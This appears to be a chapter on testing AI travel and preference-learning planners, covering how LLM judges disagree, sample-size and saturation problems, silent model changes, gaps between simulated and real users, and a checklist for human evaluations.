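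Even the ranking of planners can change with the judge. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared planners' itineraries with real ones from travel agencies. Two language models judged how well each itinerary suited the traveller, seeing each pair in both orders. A reward model, trained to distinguish a request's own itinerary from one for a similar request, made the same comparison. The language models judged 23.2% of o1-mini's plans and 12.9% of GPT-4o's better than the real itinerary. The reward model reversed the ranking, with 12.4% for o1-mini and 22.3% for GPT-4o. A developer who used only one of these judges would not have seen that the choice of planner depended on it.

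### How many tasks are enough?

SimBench also shows how many tasks a test can need. Adding worked examples of past decisions raised GPT-4o's score by 0.028, but the minimum detectable effect for this comparison was 0.047 with 47 tasks. The detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a gain of 0.028 would take

$$n = 47 \times \left(\frac{0.047}{0.028}\right)^2 \approx 132$$

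tasks, which is in line with Shah's estimate of roughly 130.

With 47 tasks, a test would detect a true gain of 0.028 about 39% of the time. The measured gain would have to be at least 0.033 to count as significant, so a significant result from a test this small would overstate the benefit. The estimate of 130 tasks is uncertain because it assumes the measured gain is the true one. If the true gain were 0.015, the test would need about 460 tasks.

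SimBench covers only nine synthetic people, and another 85 tasks for them would provide little evidence about someone with different habits.

#### Tasks that have become too easy

Even a larger test may not distinguish two methods if the planner already solves most of the tasks. With the typed blocks and conflict rule, Llama 3.3 70B scored perfectly on two of the 47 tasks, GPT-4o on eight and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 35. For each model, Shah made five comparisons between this representation and an alternative. The differences were large enough for the benchmark to detect reliably in all five for Llama, three for GPT-4o and two for Claude.

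Saturation can make a test look more precise than it is. For worked examples on Claude, the minimum detectable effect was just 0.017, because most tasks got a perfect score with and without them. But Claude already averaged 0.954, so its score could not have risen by more than 0.046. The tasks were too easy to reveal much benefit, so a null result here does not show that worked examples are useless to a strong model.

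Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but choosing them by their scores in the same test introduces a bias. Some tasks score low through bad luck and would probably improve on a rerun with any method. Shah estimated each task's room for improvement from separate conditions and found a correlation of 0.24 with the benefit of worked examples. If he had used the baseline score from the comparison itself, the correlation would have doubled to 0.48, with about half of it due to this bias. A developer should therefore use one set of runs to choose hard tasks and another to compare methods.

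#### Models that change between runs

Companies can change a commercial model without renaming it. When Shah reran the typed blocks on GPT-4o in October with the same prompts and settings as in July, the score was 0.035 lower. That drop is larger than the gain from worked examples, which the benchmark was too small to detect. A developer who tested the old method in July and the new one in October could easily mistake a change in the model for a difference between the methods.

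Shah attributes the drop to a change in the planner. GPT-4o was also the judge, so a change in its scoring could have contributed, although scores for flat profiles barely moved. Rescoring saved plans from before the drop would help separate these explanations, since only the judge could have changed.

The prompts need checking too. An earlier version of Shah's study wrongly reported that worked examples helped every model, partly because the software had replaced missing data with plausible text without warning. Shah now publishes a program that rebuilds each prompt and checks that it matches the stored result.

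### Simulated and real users

Simulated users let researchers test hundreds of conversations overnight, but they can also make a system look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 simulators gave the same customer service agent the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated users tended to supply every detail at the start and rarely expressed annoyance. When GPT-4o played the user, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

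Simulated users that reveal preferences unprompted are a serious problem for testing preference learning, because much of the task is getting that information from people. If a simulator outputs "I like cold drinks with some flavour, but no caffeine after lunch" before the system has asked, it has supplied most of what the system was supposed to find out.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Replacing the check with a language model's ratings would not solve this, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent's manner much more favourably than people did and its success slightly less favourably.

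The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That difference could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

They then tested 18 of the tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and on 39.0% of those it had passed 60% of the time. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to how they were selected. The researchers classified each task from five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing all five. This doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%.

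The simulator also predicted real success rates less accurately for some groups than for others. The average difference between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among people aged 55 and over, this gap was almost 19 points. A planner tuned with a simulator could therefore improve in simulation while continuing to misunderstand the same people.

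PRISM-X gives a more favourable result for broad comparisons. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants, using the person's profile from two years earlier. The simulated participants ranked the four chat models in broadly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less well than would be possible given how consistent people are in their own judgements. They also talked about different topics from the real participants and were more influenced by a model's position on the screen. Simulated participants might therefore help a developer choose between two methods, but not find out whether a particular person likes the plan made for them.

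#### Testing the simulator

A developer might hope to solve these problems by choosing a simulator with a high realism score. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such scores by introducing ten kinds of fault into simulated users and checking whether each evaluation method gave the faulty users lower scores. For example, they told some users to approve broken work, removed other users' requirements, and made others favour a particular agent.

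Four existing methods detected six, six, five and none of the ten faults. No method detected favouritism towards one agent, even though it changed the agents' rankings. Some overall scores were higher for users who accepted broken work.

The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but they designed it after seeing where other measures failed, so it might miss different faults. They then used it to compare six simulators on 351 real work sessions. No simulator was best at all three of ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and preserving each individual's goals and manner. The simulator that ranked agents best did not resemble real users most closely.

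One of the faults could easily arise in a system that learns preferences from old conversations. If a person complained about a previous agent's mistakes, the model writing their profile may describe them as a critical person. The simulated user then complains about good plans too, and a planner trained with it may learn to satisfy a preference the real user does not have.

### A checklist for testing plans with people

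1. **Match the measure to the plan.** Use choices when the outcome is purely a matter of taste. When people have to carry out the plan, also record whether they succeed and how long they take, then ask whether they would choose it again.
2. **Make the comparison blind.** Hide which system wrote each plan, randomise the order, and assign the plan to use independently of the person's choice. Include a plan from a system that knows only what most people like.
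3. **Allow for inconsistency.** If people repeat only 80% of their choices when they see the same pairs again, a system that predicts 78% of them has little left to gain.
4. **Set the sample size in advance.** Base it on the smallest improvement that would be worth having, and recruit people of different ages and dialects if the system will serve them.
5. **Check the judge on difficult cases.** Have the users themselves rate pairs of similar plans from the real planners. Report the judge's agreement with them on single constraints as well as whole plans, and repeat the main comparison with a different judge.
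6. **Count the perfect scores.** If most tasks are perfect under both methods, write harder ones before concluding that the methods are equal.
7. **Run the conditions together.** Test every method on the same day, save the full prompts and plans, and rescore some old plans each time to see whether the judge has changed.
8. **Confirm simulated results with people.** Use at least two simulators for the broad comparison. Then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the order of the methods changes.
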